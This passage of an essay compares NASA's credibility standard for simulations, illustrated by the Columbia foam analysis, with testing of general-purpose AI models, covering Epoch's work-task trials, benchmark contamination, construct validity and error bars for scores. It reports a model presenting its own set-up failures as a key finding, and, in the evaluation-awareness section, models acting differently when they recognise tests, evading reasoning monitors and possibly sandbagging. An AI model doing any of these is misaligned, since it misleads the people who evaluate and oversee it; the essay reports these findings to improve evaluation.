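| The capability and results assessments | Validation is at about level 2 for small debris. The fit between the model and this use is at level 1 at best. |
| Explicit caveats | The foam may be 640 times the volume of the largest test projectile. The tests used single tiles. The formula ignores the tile's dense lower layer. We don't know where the foam hit. |
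| The risks of accepting the result | If the tile has failed, the airframe could burn through during re-entry and the crew could die. |

The two levels in the third row show why it helps to assess the model separately from its use. Crater was reasonable for its normal use, judging whether small debris, usually ice on the fuel tank, threatened the shuttle at launch. Its record with small debris was little evidence of how well it would work for a block of foam the size of a suitcase.

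To meet requirement 37, the report would also have had to describe the analyst's experience. The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used the program only twice before, and he had reservations about using it on this foam. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and he didn't consult the more experienced engineers in California. The standard also recommends, but doesn't require, that reports include dissenting technical opinions, which would have given the engineers who doubted the analysis of the carbon panels an obvious place to record their doubts.

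This would have changed the conclusion from "no burn-through" to "we don't know", even though Crater would have been no more accurate, and so strengthened the case for taking pictures of the wing. Managers could still have ignored it, but they would have had a written warning about the model itself. In the actual meeting, they heard only about uncertainty in the debris's size, position and angle.

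### Trust in the source

Schroeder, Hund and Kittinger argue in *The Need for Credibility Guidance for Analyses Quantifying Margin and Uncertainty* that decision-makers who get a result without guidance on its credibility rely on their trust in the source, and may become overconfident. The authors work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, where analysts assess nuclear weapons without being able to test the full system.

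They cite psychological research which found that trustworthiness and expertise matter most in making a speaker persuasive, though composure and even accent can have an effect. A credible source can lead people to accept an argument without examining it, or can make the argument seem stronger when they do examine it. But in one of the studies, credible sources were more persuasive apparently because people thought harder about what those sources said.

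The Columbia meeting fits this account well. The managers heard that Crater was the official tool, but that didn't show it was suited to this piece of foam. Calvin Schomburg, a NASA tile expert, then said he believed there was no safety problem. Some people listening by telephone couldn't hear him, so Ham repeated his conclusion for them and asked if there were any questions. Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis.

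Schroeder and colleagues propose that analysts report on five topics, including the quality of their data and whether it represents the conditions of interest. This would give decision-makers something to judge besides the person speaking. The remedy is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The psychological studies show that the source of a claim sways people in general, but they don't show that a credibility report would lead engineers or managers to better decisions.

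### Careful work and accurate predictions

A credibility report can also lead people to trust a model too much. Barna Szabó, of Engineering Software Research and Development, argues that NASA's levels measure how well people followed a process rather than how large the model's errors are. His company sells simulation software, so it has a commercial interest in how buyers judge such products. He gives the example of a manager who needs to know a spacecraft's margins of safety to within 3 percent. Even if the model fully complied with the standard, a chart of levels would show the manager how carefully the engineers had worked, but not whether the margins were that accurate. Szabó therefore warns of an "illusion of trustworthiness".

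An example from Babula and colleagues illustrates his point. They applied the 2008 version of the scale to a model of vibrations in the James Webb Space Telescope. A team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was independently checking the contractor's work, but Goddard also led the project, so this counted as an internal review and earned level 2. The same checks by a different NASA centre would have earned level 4. The model's predictions would have been equally accurate either way, though there is good reason to value outside reviewers, because they are more likely to be unbiased.

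Babula and colleagues largely accept this limitation. They write that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". It rates the results, and the rigour of the work behind them, on factors that affect credibility, and the decision-maker makes the final judgement. They assume that more rigorous work generally deserves more trust when everything else, including the estimated uncertainty, is equal, so a high level on the scale does not replace an error estimate.

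Requirement 33 of the standard separately calls for an estimate, so Szabó's criticism applies more to the levels than to the whole report. But a programme can comply by stating that it has no estimate. The uncertainty factor would then get a low level, and an accurate chart would show this, but a busy reader could overlook one low bar among ten high ones. Even a high level for validation doesn't establish how large the error is, because it only requires results to "compare favorably" with measurements, and each programme decides what counts as favourable.

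Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) compared five approaches to judging simulations for industry in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*. They rated NASA's standard among the most scientifically grounded, but found all five approaches "largely declarative", meaning that they rely on what model builders say about their own work. NASA's top level for technical review is a strong check because it requires independent reviewers to reproduce the outcomes. But the standard doesn't require any technical review, only that people report the findings of reviews that were done.

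Barbedienne and colleagues add that combining credible models doesn't necessarily produce a credible combined model, because small errors in each can add up to a large one. The Columbia analysis was vulnerable to this problem because it relied on a sequence of trajectory, damage, heat and stress calculations. Even if each model had been rated honestly, separate ratings would not have shown how an error in Crater affected the final answer about burn-through.

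### Why NASA sets no minimum level

NASA requires people to verify and validate their models, and to determine and report the level a model reaches on each factor, but it doesn't set minimum levels because the evidence a decision needs depends on what is at stake. A rough model may be good enough for comparing early designs, but not for deciding whether a damaged shuttle can safely return. Since the standard is meant to apply to every kind of simulation NASA uses, a single minimum would be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others.

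Each programme is instead supposed to set its own thresholds, and its reports must show any gap between these and the levels achieved. In *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, Blattnig and Green had likewise separated required levels from achieved ones. They developed their scale while NASA was considering what to include in the standard. To help programmes set their thresholds, the standard suggests rating how serious a decision's consequences are and how much the decision depends on the model. A decision depends more on the model when there is less evidence from the real system. By this measure, the managers who refused to seek images of Columbia's wing made their decision more dependent on Crater.

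The drawback is that the people who set the thresholds may also want a favourable answer. In 2003 the shuttle programme was under heavy pressure to keep to its launch schedule, and it could have chosen thresholds that Crater met. NASA's main safeguard is its technical authority, which must ensure that the acceptance criteria, including these thresholds, are appropriate. Requirements cannot be dropped or changed without its approval. The accident board had recommended that NASA put technical requirements, and all waivers to them, under an independent authority, because the shuttle programme had been responsible for both safety and the schedule.

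## Benchmark scores and real work: how testing a general-purpose model differs from validating a simulation

In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, published results from testing six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work. Two of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results but finished 17 percentage points apart on the work tasks. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

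NASA's rules for reporting simulation results assume that a model represents a specific thing, such as a shuttle wing, and that engineers can state the conditions under which they have checked it. Both assumptions are much weaker for a general-purpose AI model, which is why Epoch learned so little about its own work from a tie on benchmarks.

### Epoch's test on its own work

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. GPT-6.2 Astra matched it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A buyer who relied on the index would have had no reason to prefer either model. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Fable averaged 82 percent on Epoch's tasks and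 Astra averaged 65 percent.

Epoch ran an earlier round in October, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). It had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

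People graded the models' work against a rubric, a list of what Epoch would expect from an employee's version. The score is the share of items met, and 100 percent means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't put the models 65 percent of the way to automating the work, because the items they met may have been the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

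One of their examples shows how mostly competent work can be useless. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader could give such a report credit on many items even though its main conclusion came from a set-up mistake.

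In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason to have people do the grading. Two Claude models did best, analysing a data centre to a contractor's standard but not an employee's.

The study is small and covers one employer, whose staff mostly do research and explain it to the public. Epoch also set the standard that the models failed to meet. With 11 tasks, as in October, a 17-point gap between two models could be due in large part to which tasks Epoch chose. If the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0 to 34 points.

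The finding that "none met the standard on any task" also depends on which tasks stayed in the test. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Dropping tasks that models can do makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but it makes the models look further from replacing staff than they are. Since the models worked alone, their scores also don't measure how much they would help an employee who checked and corrected their work.

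These limits don't make the index a better guide to Epoch's work. The more cautious conclusion is that Epoch couldn't tell from the index which of the two models would do better, and that a high rank didn't mean a model could do the work unaided.

### What stands in for what

In a simulation, the computer model stands in for a real object, called its referent. In an AI evaluation, the system being tested is the real thing, and the tasks stand in for whatever people will later ask it to do.

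AI testers can run the actual product thousands of times before release, whereas Boeing's engineers couldn't test Columbia's re-entry even once beforehand. But nobody knows everything that people will ask a general-purpose model to do, so testers can't check whether a benchmark's tasks resemble those requests in kind, difficulty or proportion.

The proportions of different tasks can greatly change an overall success rate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete its researchers' work on their own. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the software that serves models to users. If a team's tasks were four-fifths monitoring and one-fifth serving software, the agents would succeed 68 percent of the time. With the proportions reversed, the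 same agents would succeed 36 percent of the time.

Some benchmarks are designed to cover real work, such as OpenAI's GDPval, which was built with help from hundreds of experts and tests models on job tasks from 44 occupations. Models matched industry professionals on it soon after its release, yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that the economic effects of AI were still muted in February 2026. It attributes this to the need to run benchmarks quickly and automatically, which favours tidy tasks with clear endings. That is probably part of the explanation, but companies also take time to adopt new tools, so muted economic effects are weak evidence against any particular benchmark.

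One way to get a referent is to name a specific use. Epoch did this by comparing models with the standard for its own staff. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and the headline figure is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Both tests support a much clearer claim than a general benchmark does, but only about the work they cover.

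### Extrapolating to new tasks

Engineers can sometimes trust a simulation a little beyond the conditions they have tested because they know why it works. A steel beam, for instance, bends in proportion to the load until the steel begins to yield. An engineer who has tested a beam at two loads can predict how far it will bend at a third, and estimate where the prediction will stop holding. Crater shows that a formula alone isn't enough, but people could at least see from the formula which quantities mattered, so anyone could check the foam's diameter against an approved maximum.

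A language model gets its abilities from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on its training material. No equation relates those numbers to the difficulty of a task, so a tester who has measured success on easy tasks can't calculate it for hard ones. In Epoch's tests on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its runs at the base difficulty and 17 percent at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85 percent. Any player would win less often at a harder setting, but a tester couldn't have calculated the size of the drop from the 98 percent result.

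People usually guess how a model will do on untested tasks from what they know about other people, which can mislead them badly. Early in 2026, an Epoch researcher asked Claude Code to rebuild the web interface of an economic model with more than forty parameters. It produced a working site, although many of the numbers were wrong. Claude's browser extension struggled to copy an article from Google Docs into a newsletter. Few people who could build the site would struggle to copy the article. Current models use computers far better than those did, but their weaknesses are still hard to guess from their strengths.

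METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. This length has grown fairly steadily, and Epoch AI used the trend to forecast when models would manage the web interface. Epoch AI also noted that the lengths were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, so a model that could handle five-hour software tasks might manage only three to eight minutes of clicking through windows. The trend held in both areas, but the task length in one was a poor guide to the task length in the other.

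### Inputs without a range

Unlike Crater, a language model takes any text, often with images, files and the contents of someone's computer. A user can't check whether a request lies within the tested range the way a Crater user could check the foam's diameter.

A task that looks routine can depend on a detail the tester didn't think to vary. ShellBench is a benchmark of personal errands that surrounds an AI agent with emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, in 79.5 percent of cases agents failed to account for a child who needed collecting from school. About a tenth of the attempts that got the right result still broke at least one safety requirement. A scheduling test that showed only the relevant appointments would not have revealed the failure to account for the child.

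Testers can still describe a domain, but only in words. They can report which languages they tested, how long the documents were, which tools the model had, and whether anyone planted misleading material. Such a description won't settle every new case, but it would let a user see that a model was tested on ten-page English documents, not on a thousand pages of Portuguese.

### A system that keeps changing

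Epoch's October results covered Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. By mid-November, both companies had released newer versions. Epoch's average for Astra was 65 percent in both rounds, while its average for Fable rose from 65 to 82 percent, which suggests that the effects of the updates could not have been predicted. The tasks may have differed somewhat between rounds, so the size of Fable's rise is uncertain. On the index, Astra rose from 169 to about 174 and Fable from 166 to 174.

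Engineers who update a simulation normally know what they changed and can rerun the checks that the change affects. A company that buys access to an AI model usually learns only that a new version exists, and it can't tell from the version number which of its old test results still apply.

The scaffold, the software that runs the model, can matter as much as a model update. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a model has to work out by exploring. In the results that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with an adapter made for the provider's models and 70.3 percent with the standard software. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 in one software environment, Pi, and lost to it in another, Claude Code, so which model ranked higher depended on the software.

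### Tests that the model has seen

A simulation can fit the data used to tune it and still predict badly, so its builders usually hold back some measurements and compare the finished simulation with those. This works because the builders control which data go into the tuning. Outside testers of a language model don't choose its training data and often can't inspect it, and even the developers may not know whether that data includes a forum post containing a benchmark's answers.

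Mercor, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval and compared models' scores on these tasks with their scores on GDPval's public set.

| Model | Public tasks | New tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
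| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 came last of these five on the public tasks and first on the new ones. The new tasks may be harder, which would explain lower scores overall but not so easily a change in ranking. Some models may have been trained on the public tasks, or their developers may have tuned them for that style of work without using the answers. We can't tell from the scores how much each of these explanations contributed, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are inadequate. Still, a buyer with fresh tasks of its own would have had good reason to distrust the public ranking.

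Epoch's video-game tests included *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly a decade old. Models have learned a lot about it in training, so Epoch also had them play the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's hardest, so win rates for the two games aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that Astra wasn't relying only on what it had learned about the original in training. Models' prior exposure to test material also contributed to the eventual withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

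### Tests that the model recognises

An AI model may behave differently if something in the task indicates that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Simulation has no counterpart to it, because foam hits a tile the same way whether or not anyone is measuring.

Since at least 2025, models have been able to tell tests from real use better than chance. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources came from an evaluation or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

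Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Extra training cut the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate of covert actions, while unawareness raised it. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the test.

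Newer models have shown stronger signs of evaluation awareness than those models did. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra, although both performed similarly on most tests of alignment, or how well a model behaves as its developer intends. The card also reports that the newer model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

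Mowshowitz concludes that equal alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests have become more misleading. His worry is reasonable, but comparing scores alone doesn't show how much a model's behaviour depends on recognising the test, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. To measure this dependence, a tester has to change the model's belief about being tested, as Schoen and colleagues did, and see whether its behaviour changes.

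A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some scores much more than others. A model that detected Epoch's test would still have had to design a good chart, so awareness can't do much to inflate a score for difficult work. It can easily inflate a score for good conduct, because a model that can recognise the right behaviour needs only to display it during the test. On tests for dangerous capabilities, awareness could lead a model to underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging.

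### Does the benchmark measure what it names?

A general benchmark has no single referent, so its designers usually say that it measures an ability, such as reasoning, and rely on that ability being useful elsewhere. Construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is named after, therefore serves much of the purpose that comparison with a referent serves for a simulation.

Andrew Bean, who led the study of people using chatbots for medical advice, also led the largest review of this question. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), he and his colleagues selected 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine experts then examined the papers, using a common set of questions about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how its designers chose and scored the tasks, and what they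 concluded.

About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned concepts whose meaning is disputed. About 53 percent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These figures reflect what the papers reported, so a benchmark without such evidence may still be good, but its users have little way of knowing whether it is.

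Psychologists have faced this problem for decades because they cannot measure intelligence or anxiety directly. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed checking a test against two other kinds of test. The first measures the same trait by a different method, and its results should agree with those of the original test, which is called convergent evidence. The second measures a different trait, and its results should agree much less, even when the method is the same, which is called discriminant evidence.

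Suppose someone builds a multiple-choice reasoning test and gives it and two other tests to thirty models. The invented figures below are correlations, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order with the same relative gaps between them, and 0 means their scores are unrelated.

| The new reasoning test compared with | If it measures reasoning | If it measures something else |
|---|---|---|
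| A reasoning test with written answers | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| A multiple-choice test of geography | 0.40 | 0.90 |

In the right-hand column, the models that do well on the new test are the ones that do well on multiple-choice geography, so the test probably rewards skill with answer options or a good memory, even if its name suggests something else. The first row alone can't show what the test measures, because a high correlation there could arise just from some models being better at everything.

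Nearly any two AI benchmarks will correlate if the sample runs from weak models to strong ones, because newer and larger models tend to beat older and smaller ones at most things. A more demanding check compares models of similar overall strength. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from Epoch's index. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Astra trailed by 164 to 167 on the software version of the index, while its 170 on the mathematics version was a record. This is only modest evidence that the two versions measure different abilities, because Epoch's October brief gave overall scores for the same two models that were two or three points higher, a difference about as large as the gap in software scores.

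Comparing the index as a whole with results on Epoch's work tasks tests whether the two measures agree. In October, models with downloadable weights struggled even with well-defined tasks, and such models also tend to score lower on the index, so the measures agree about large differences. They agree less well about the leading models, as the November gap shows. This pattern is also common in tests of people, where an entrance exam can separate strong applicants from weak ones but be nearly useless for choosing between the top two.

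### Can anyone validate a simulation?

The comparison so far may make simulations seem more trustworthy than they are. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can validate a numerical model of an open natural system, such as the groundwater beneath a valley. Governments were using such models to help choose sites for nuclear waste, and the three researchers worried that calling the models "validated" would persuade people that their predictions were reliable.

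A natural system is open in the sense that modellers never know everything that affects it. For example, they measure the rock at a few boreholes and have to guess the rest. If their model then predicts a water level correctly, it is a logical fallacy to conclude that the model is right, because a different model might have predicted the same level, or two errors in this one might have cancelled out. Further matches can increase confidence, but they always confirm the model only partially, and a model that has matched the past may fail when conditions change. Oreskes and her colleagues concluded that such models are most useful for guiding further study and testing ideas.

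Much of this also applies to Crater, whose good record with small debris didn't extend to the Columbia foam, and to any forecast of how buried waste will behave in ten thousand years, since nobody can measure the referent even though it exists in principle. A benchmark for a general-purpose model therefore has more in common with a simulation of an open system than a comparison with a simulated steel beam suggests.

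Two replies limit the objection. First, NASA uses "validation" to mean accuracy for an intended use, not proof that a model is true. That accuracy is a matter of degree, and partial confirmation can support it. Second, several of the differences remain even for groundwater models. The people who build a groundwater model know which measurements they tuned it to, the physics of flow through rock is the same in the next valley even if the rock is different, and the model can't detect when it is being tested.

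The objection does weaken the claims that AI evaluation is uniquely uncertain and that engineers have a settled method AI testers need only copy. Oreskes and her colleagues wanted simulation builders to say "confirmed under these conditions" instead of "validated", and that wording suits an AI benchmark just as well.

### Which practices carry over

The reporting duties that would have helped at the Columbia briefings need the least change to apply to general-purpose models. A model report can state the use that a test is meant to support, describe the tested conditions, warn readers about uses outside them, and give an estimate of uncertainty or say that no estimate is available. None of this requires equations or a single referent. For Epoch's November result, the stated use would be work on Epoch's own tasks by a model with no human help, and the report would warn readers not to apply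 the 17-point gap to other employers or to staff who use the models as assistants.

Testers can't expect one round of validation to cover most uses of a general-purpose model, as an engineer might with a simulation. NASA's highest level for validation requires a simulation to agree with the real system across its whole range of operation, and nobody can state that range for a system that accepts any request. Testers need to test each named use separately instead of relying on a single referent. Where an engineer would extrapolate from an equation, testers need new tasks at the new level of difficulty. They also need to record the model version and scaffold, and repeat important tests when either changes.

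Testers also need something stronger than held-out data, because they don't control what the model is trained on. New or private tasks help when a model may have seen the old ones in training, as Epoch's use of a game's sequel shows. They don't help when a model can recognise that it is being tested. For that, testers need experiments that vary whether the model believes it is in a test.

Something close to ordinary validation is still possible for a narrow enough use, such as the chart-making task that Epoch dropped from its test. Epoch knows what requests its staff make and what an acceptable chart looks like, and people there can inspect every result. Epoch now partly automates this task in its daily work with Fable 5.1, because the model made acceptable charts for it most of the time. The model's successor would need to pass the same check.

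## Two models a few points apart: sampling error and grader error

Developers often publish tables of scores with the highest in bold, and readers take a lead of two or three points as proof that one model is better. Only 16 percent of the benchmark papers in Bean's 2025 review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most did not check whether chance could explain such a gap. Much current advice on how to check goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), by a researcher at Anthropic.

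Miller imagines a buyer choosing between two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, for programming and mathematics. The buyer has both models' scores on three real benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| HumanEval | Python programming | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| MGSM | School mathematics in several languages | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% |

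Dreadnought leads on two of the three tests, by slightly more than it trails on the third. That makes it look like the better choice, but the buyer doesn't yet know how much of each gap comes from the particular questions in the test.

### The standard error of a score

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger collection of similar questions. A model has some true accuracy p on that collection, and its benchmark score will usually be a little above or below p. The standard error is the typical size of that difference.

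To calculate it, count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, so that the average is p. A right answer has probability p and lies 1 − p above the average. A wrong answer has probability 1 − p and lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the questions are independent, their variances add up, and the number of right answers out of n has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a score divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

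SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so testers use the observed score instead. For a score of 80 percent on GPQA Diamond, a popular set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.8 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about 5.6 points here, so it runs from 74.4 to 85.6 percent. If testers drew many such tests and built an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. Halving the width would take four times as many questions.

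### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that questions are drawn independently, which is not true of many benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has about 9,600 questions on fewer than 600 passages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong together. MGSM contains only 250 different problems, each in ten languages.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for surveys and similar data. For every pair of questions in the same group, the analyst multiplies their differences from the average score, then adds the sum of these products, divided by n², to the ordinary variance. The products roughly cancel out if answers within a group are unrelated. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the products are mostly positive and each group counts as little more than one question.

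Miller tried this on real results from Anthropic's models. The standard error barely changed on RACE-H, another reading test, going from 0.46 to 0.51 points. It rose from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM and tripled on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, DROP's 9,600 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

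### Running each question more than once

A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. Averaging K runs of each question divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged.

In his example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. Randomness in the answers then accounts for two thirds of the variance. Two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. A tester who treated ten runs of 198 questions as 1,980 separate questions would get a standard error of 1.1 points in this example, instead of the correct 2.2.

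Testers could instead remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller advises against this because it can change the score itself. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between one third and 100 percent, so that its expected score is 67 percent. At temperature zero it always gives its more probable answer, so it answers correctly every question on which its chance was above one half, and scores 75 percent.

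### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models tend to find the same questions hard. If a test happens to include a lot of hard ones, both scores fall and the gap between them changes much less. An analyst who treats the two scores as unrelated ignores this and overestimates the uncertainty of the gap. A paired comparison allows for it:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

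Here r is the correlation between the two models' question-by-question results. Suppose one model scores 80 percent and another 86 percent on the same 198 questions, with standard errors of 2.8 and 2.5 points. If the analyst ignores the pairing, the standard error of the six-point gap is 3.8 points and the interval runs from −1.4 to 13.4, so the models could be equally good. If the analyst accounts for the pairing and r is 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.7 points and the interval runs from 0.8 to 11.2. The higher-scoring model's lead is then statistically significant, though it could be less than a point.

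The extra precision comes from comparing the models only on the questions where their results differ. In the same example, with a correlation of about 0.5, both models might get 150 questions right and another 20 wrong. Those 170 questions don't show which model is better. Only the stronger model is right on 20 of the other 28, and only the weaker model is right on 8. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4 percent of the time.

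Nobody can do this calculation from two published scores alone. It needs the question-by-question results, or at least the correlation, so Miller asks developers to publish paired differences and correlations along with the scores. For Galleon and Dreadnought he gives these figures, which allow for the grouped questions in MGSM:

| Benchmark | Galleon's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
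| MATH | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Only the MATH result is significant. If the buyer had treated MGSM's 2,500 questions as independent and the two scores as unrelated, the interval would have run from −5.0 to −0.4, and Dreadnought would have seemed to have a real lead on MGSM.

Miller concludes that a careful analyst would tend to reverse the first impression and prefer Galleon. That goes too far, because failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. On HumanEval, Dreadnought could be as much as seven points better, so a buyer who mainly writes Python would still have some reason to choose it.

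### How many questions a test needs

A small test can also miss a real difference. If the true gap between two models is six points and the standard error of the measured gap is 2.7 points, about 40 percent of such tests will show no significant difference.

Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point gap 80 percent of the time, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The first figure should be about 730, because with the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes, the variance of the gap on a single question is 1/12, not 1/9. More importantly, the suggested minimum rests on an example that assumes no randomness in the answers. Testers can remove this randomness on some multiple-choice tests by reading off the probability a model gives to each option, but not when the model reasons in writing before it answers. With one run per question and as much randomness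 as in Miller's earlier example, the test would need about 3,600 questions.

Repeated runs can make up much of the shortfall. Under the same assumptions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest gap that a 198-question test can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined millions of real answers and found that this usually works in practice, because the randomness of two models' answers to the same test typically adds more noise to the gap than the choice of questions does. Extra runs use computing time, but they are often cheaper than having experts write more questions.

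### This benchmark, or all questions like it

NIST AI 800-3 (Keller et al.) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The two need different error bars. If a model answers each of 198 questions ten times, and difficulty is spread as in Miller's example, the standard error is 0.9 points for its accuracy on those questions and 2.2 points for its generalized accuracy. More runs would bring the first figure close to zero, but the second would never fall below about 2.1 because the test would still contain only 198 questions.

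A simple average can estimate either kind of accuracy, provided the analyst calculates the right standard error for it. Keller and colleagues also try a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, a method common in other fields that AI testers rarely use. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability a, each question has a difficulty d, and the chance p that the model answers the question correctly follows

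ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. Averaging p over the curve gives the generalized accuracy, since the curve also covers questions nobody has written yet. For example, a model with an ability of 2 has an 88 percent chance of answering a question of average difficulty (d = 0) correctly, and a 62 percent chance on a harder question (d = 1.5). If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5, the model's generalized accuracy is about 81 percent. This is lower than 88 percent because hard questions reduce the model's chance of a correct answer more than easy ones raise it.

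Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using GPQA Diamond and two broader benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST, the GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, but its intervals were often narrower. On GPQA Diamond, intervals calculated by the simple method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself.

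The GLMM gets its extra precision from extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty curve, and NIST notes that analysts can only partly check these. None of the methods can make the questions a fair sample. People choose benchmark questions deliberately, often because they are hard for models, so "all questions of that kind" may not match anyone's real needs.

The GLMM also estimates each question's difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted how hard questions were for the models. NIST suggests that models and people may struggle with different questions, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

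On BIG-Bench Hard, some of the models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic task, their results on the table task varied more from one question to the next but less across repeated runs of the same question. A tester who wanted a more precise score would therefore gain more from new questions on the table task and from repeated runs on the logic task.

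### When the test is small

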